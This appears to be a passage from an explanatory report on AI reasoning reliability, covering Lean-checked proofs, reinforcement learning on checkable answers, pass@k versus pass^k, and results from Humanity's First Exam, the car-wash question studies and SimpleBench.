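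A Lean check also does not establish that anyone understands the proof or that a written version is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined one such case. They found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof published with it.

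### Learning from checked answers

Google DeepMind attributed its 2025 IMO result to reinforcement learning, longer thinking and exploring several solutions in parallel. It had also given the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints. Because these changes were made together, the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning on checkable answers compares each of a model's 16 solutions to a problem with the average of the group. How strongly training reinforces a solution depends on its advantage:

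A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the solution's reward (1 if its final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in a solution with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in a solution with a negative one. The process then repeats with the updated model on more problems.

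If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. With fewer right solutions, each would have a larger advantage, and training would reinforce it more strongly.

Reinforcement learning differs from next-token training in two ways that matter for long arguments. The model learns from text it has written itself, which removes the mismatch caused by teacher forcing. It also gets the full reward if it makes a mistake but corrects it and reaches the right answer, so it can learn to correct itself.

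The loop also has a blind spot. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is 15% if p is 1%, but only 0.16% if p is 0.01%. The training therefore needs problems the model can already solve occasionally.

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. Developers can instead reward formal proofs that Lean accepts, or have another model grade proofs written in prose, with the weaknesses of model graders.

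Checking is just as useful after training. If a model proves a theorem in 20% of its attempts, 16 attempts will include at least one valid proof 97% of the time, but a person or program has to identify it. Lean does this almost perfectly. The Brief (2026) describes a system in which a model proposed steps and Lean checked them. The system solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures about number sequences, for hundreds of dollars per problem.

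### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Several groups, including Yue and colleagues (2025), found that reinforcement learning improves pass@1 but can leave a model with a lower pass@k than its base model when k is large.

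A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen. The base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and the other in 5%. After training, it solves the first problem in 95% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 47.5%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

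In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trace this loss to choices that the training data doesn't explain. They trained small models further on graph problems like Bachmann and Nagarajan's. When the training solutions ran from the centre to the goal, pass@1 improved steadily, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell. The models became very confident about which branch to take, even when they chose the wrong one. When the solutions ran backwards from the goal, which left no branch to choose, the models were nearly perfect at every k.

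In these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues mainly trained the models on worked solutions rather than with rewards, which suggests that the reward is not the only cause. They saw the same pattern in a smaller test with reinforcement learning. They also recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining, by making the models begin their solutions in more varied ways. The models could therefore still use the other methods but had become much less likely to do so.

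The evidence favours greater reliability, rather than new ability, as the main effect in small models. For long arguments, though, this distinction matters less than it seems. As in the Tower of Hanoi, a small gain in accuracy per step can turn almost certain failure on a 1,000-step argument into likely success. The base model arguably already had the ability, since enough attempts would eventually produce the argument, but it would need too many for the ability to be usable.

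### Success outside checkable problems

Sceptics reply that models have succeeded only where someone can check the answer. Some people who expect very rapid AI progress describe almost the same limit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". He considers that a very large and dangerous category because it includes improving AI itself.

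Within mathematics, one version of the sceptics' reply has already failed. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), the leading mathematician Timothy Gowers noted that nearly all the most famous problems models had solved were settled by counterexamples. This would fit the sceptics' view if counterexamples were always easy to check. But Gowers also observed that models could prove difficult statements, and that it is not always clear what counts as a counterexample. That month, one of OpenAI's results was the first non-sofic group, which group theorists had long sought. Such a result requires a proof that the group is non-sofic. By November, models had also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, neither of which is a counterexample.

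Gowers still saw limits, because models work so much faster than people that he would have expected far more results if they were also better at every part of mathematics. He warned that his assessment might soon be out of date.

A task that is easy to check can still be hard to do. Dekoninck and colleagues also test whether models can prove recent research results in Lean, which checks proofs automatically. In the September 2026 test, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of the statements. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%, although it answered over 90% of the research questions that asked only for a final answer. The researchers had already left out statements whose proofs would be too hard to write in Lean, because models score near zero without that selection.

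There is much less evidence about how models perform on work that can't be checked against an answer or a proof. In one small test, Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to find an interesting topic in mathematical AI and write a blog post about it. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote technically strong posts that a general reader could not follow. GLM-5.3 found a moderately interesting topic but wrote about it very badly. Only Claude Opus produced a relevant post with new insights, though the post still needed editing.

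## Easy questions asked repeatedly: how reliable the best models are now

People usually ask a model an everyday question once and act on the answer, so they need the model to be right consistently. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits tasks such as searching for a proof, where the user can make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, has a pass@4 of 99.99% but a pass^4 of 66%.

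### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers in a row (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

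The researchers tested 18 models in November 2026. The best five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When every answer had to be right, they passed 80.5–92.4% of the families, averaging 85.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

These results are better than independent errors would produce. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were scattered at random, it would pass

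0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

of the families, but it passed 92.4%. For single-try rates of 96% and 98%, the same calculation gives 52% and 72%, well below what the top five achieved. Their errors must therefore be concentrated in particular families. If all of Astra's errors fell in the 7.6% of families it failed, it got about 29% of the answers in those families wrong and none in the rest. That looks less like occasional slips than like a few kinds of question for which it has only a partly reliable method.

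The models would probably do better on easy questions chosen at random, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five slightly older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. But the filter was not very strict. The five models made 20 attempts between them, so a question that each answered correctly 98% of the time would still have had a one-in-three chance of being kept.

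People also made mistakes on these questions. At least three out of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but they averaged 90.8% on one attempt, according to Faisal, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. If their errors were independent, people would pass only 21% of the families. Their errors presumably cluster too, so the 21% figure is not an estimate of how they would do, but it does show that 92.4% isn't necessarily worse than a human score.

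The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points in the best model to 80.1 in the weakest. Progress seems slower for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that their accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while their reliability improved only slightly.

### Seeing and reasoning

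Most of the wrong answers have little to do with logic. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of them to visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. For example, a model that sees five mugs where there are six can give the wrong number even if its reasoning is correct.

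The remaining 27% of errors came from everything else. The exam's 228 questions without images fall into 57 families, covering, among other things, symbol manipulation strictly by rule, simple arithmetic, and instructions that conflict with what a model would naturally write. If the same share applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model would get at most about 1.4% of the text-only questions wrong on a single try. The true figure could be lower, since some of the remaining errors may have come from questions with images.

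Extra reasoning also helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. This suggests that the models often had a usable method for the text questions but needed more steps to apply it reliably. Longer reasoning apparently does little to make up for misreading an image.

A model can fail a family because a change that leaves the logic alone leads it to a wrong answer, or because it answers the same question correctly three times and wrongly the fourth. The 85.8% average combines both kinds of inconsistency, so it sets only an upper limit on how often such changes cause the best models to fail.

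### The car-wash question

A small example from February 2026 tests an easy inference without any difficulty in seeing the input. A Mastodon user posted a question from someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The assistants in the original post all recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the car wash question and required each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On one run, 11 correctly chose to drive. When Wunderlich ran each model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Even ten correct answers out of ten are limited evidence of reliability, because a model that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right in about one of every 20 sets of ten runs.

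Some correct answers were luck. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving on the first run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. On the next ten runs it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive. They did better than most of the models but worse than seven of them. The test consists of a single question and comes from Opper, a company that recommends giving models extra context as a remedy and sells tools for doing so, along with access to AI models.

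Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did a more careful study in *The Model Says Walk*. They point out that a model could get the car-wash question right by always recommending the car. To rule this out, they paired questions that have a hidden condition with nearly identical ones that don't. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need to bring the car.

In one experiment, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking:

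s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers to walk. A model that took account of where the car had to be would prefer driving at every distance d. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop:

s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for the coffee shop + δ

Here δ is the effect of the hidden condition. It was always negative, so the condition moved the models towards driving, but for six of them the effect was too weak at short distances to make them choose it. Those six switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres from the car wash.

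The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive", but its curve had the same shape. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, and the hidden condition lowered its scores by an average of 2.5. Subtracting that would give a score of about −1.6, or a 17% chance of walking. The model got the question right mainly because its scores favoured walking only slightly even without the hidden condition.

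Bayes' rule for the shift ciphers takes the same form when written in logarithms. The probability of an ordinary sentence could outweigh the letters GPT-4 had decoded, just as the usual advice about short distances outweighs the need to bring the car here. Text about short trips probably recommends walking much more often than driving, so next-token training is a plausible source of the preference for walking. But Li and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and nobody seems to have tested the explanation by changing the training data.

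### Conditions that apply and conditions that don't

Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, which human raters checked, and gave them to ten models. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp reverses the right answer, because a person can carry a lamp. The table shows how often four of the models acted as if the hidden condition applied:

| | When it applied | When it didn't | Difference in points |
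|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition when it was relevant, but it applied nearly a fifth of the conditions when they were irrelevant. It would have scored perfectly on a test that included only questions where the condition was relevant. The human figures may be too high, because the ratings behind them were also used to choose which questions to keep.

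The models still did worst at recognising that an object had to be at the destination. They recognised this 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time.

Asking for more reasoning did not solve the problem. Telling the four models that Li and colleagues tested to think step by step changed the difference between the two columns by at most about one point. These models may already have been reasoning by default. Telling GPT-5.4 to first list the necessary conditions made it apply more conditions that weren't there.

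The prompt can still greatly affect how reliably a model answers a single question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short structured prompt, but in at most 30% of trials when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt. By Li and colleagues' standard, the perfect score doesn't prove that the model would recommend walking if the user only wanted a gift card.

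### Failed inference or an odd question

Wrong answers to the car wash question may be partly due to its wording, as with the sentences about small kiwis. Hardly anyone would need to ask whether to drive to a car wash, so a reader who assumes the question makes sense may imagine a situation where walking is possible, such as one where the car is already there. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, describes such challenges as tests of whether a model can tell what a user means (IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*). More than a quarter of the people in Opper's test also chose to walk.

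The experiment with distances makes this a poor explanation for most of the failures. If a model assumed that the car was already at the car wash, moving the car wash 3 kilometres away would not make driving there any more sensible. The reasons models gave Wunderlich were also mostly about saving fuel and time, not about where the car was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but still recommended walking.

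The scoring of a larger test is similarly ambiguous. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that contain plenty of numbers but can't succeed, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and declined to produce a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. In another 13.5% of cases it recognised the problem but went along with the request, so it made the right inference but didn't act on it. The researchers also kept revising the questions until a strong model failed them, so the scores don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use.

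Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it. When they told four models about the problem or asked about it separately, each gave a satisfactory answer in over 90% of cases. But they did this only for requests where the model had already noticed the problem, so the result is only weak evidence about the cases where a model never mentioned it, which are the most relevant to reasoning.

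The original car-wash question is no longer much use as a test. Danilevsky says that models have now learned the answer from online discussions, so a newer model's success could come from memory.

SimpleBench is a broader collection of over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, which no model matched for a long time. The creators once wrote on the site that this average was higher than every tested model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but they have since crossed that out. Nine people are too few for an exact comparison, but trick questions in text no longer separate people from the best models as clearly as they did.

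### Why theorem provers still make easy mistakes

A theorem written in Lean states every assumption that its proof may use, but the car-wash question leaves out the deciding fact, that the car must be at the car wash. Once that fact is stated, the remaining inference is trivial. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) connects this omission with the frame problem, which AI researchers described in 1969 and which concerns how a system can work out which of the countless unstated facts matter. A model that is good at long deductions from stated premises may therefore still miss an unstated one, and missing it is poor evidence that the model can't deduce.

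There is also no checker that rejects wrong answers to everyday questions the way Lean rejects wrong proofs. Asking a question several times and taking the most common answer would correct many of the scattered errors on Humanity's First Exam, as voting did for the Tower of Hanoi. But it would not have helped the 33 models that recommended walking to the car wash on all ten runs.
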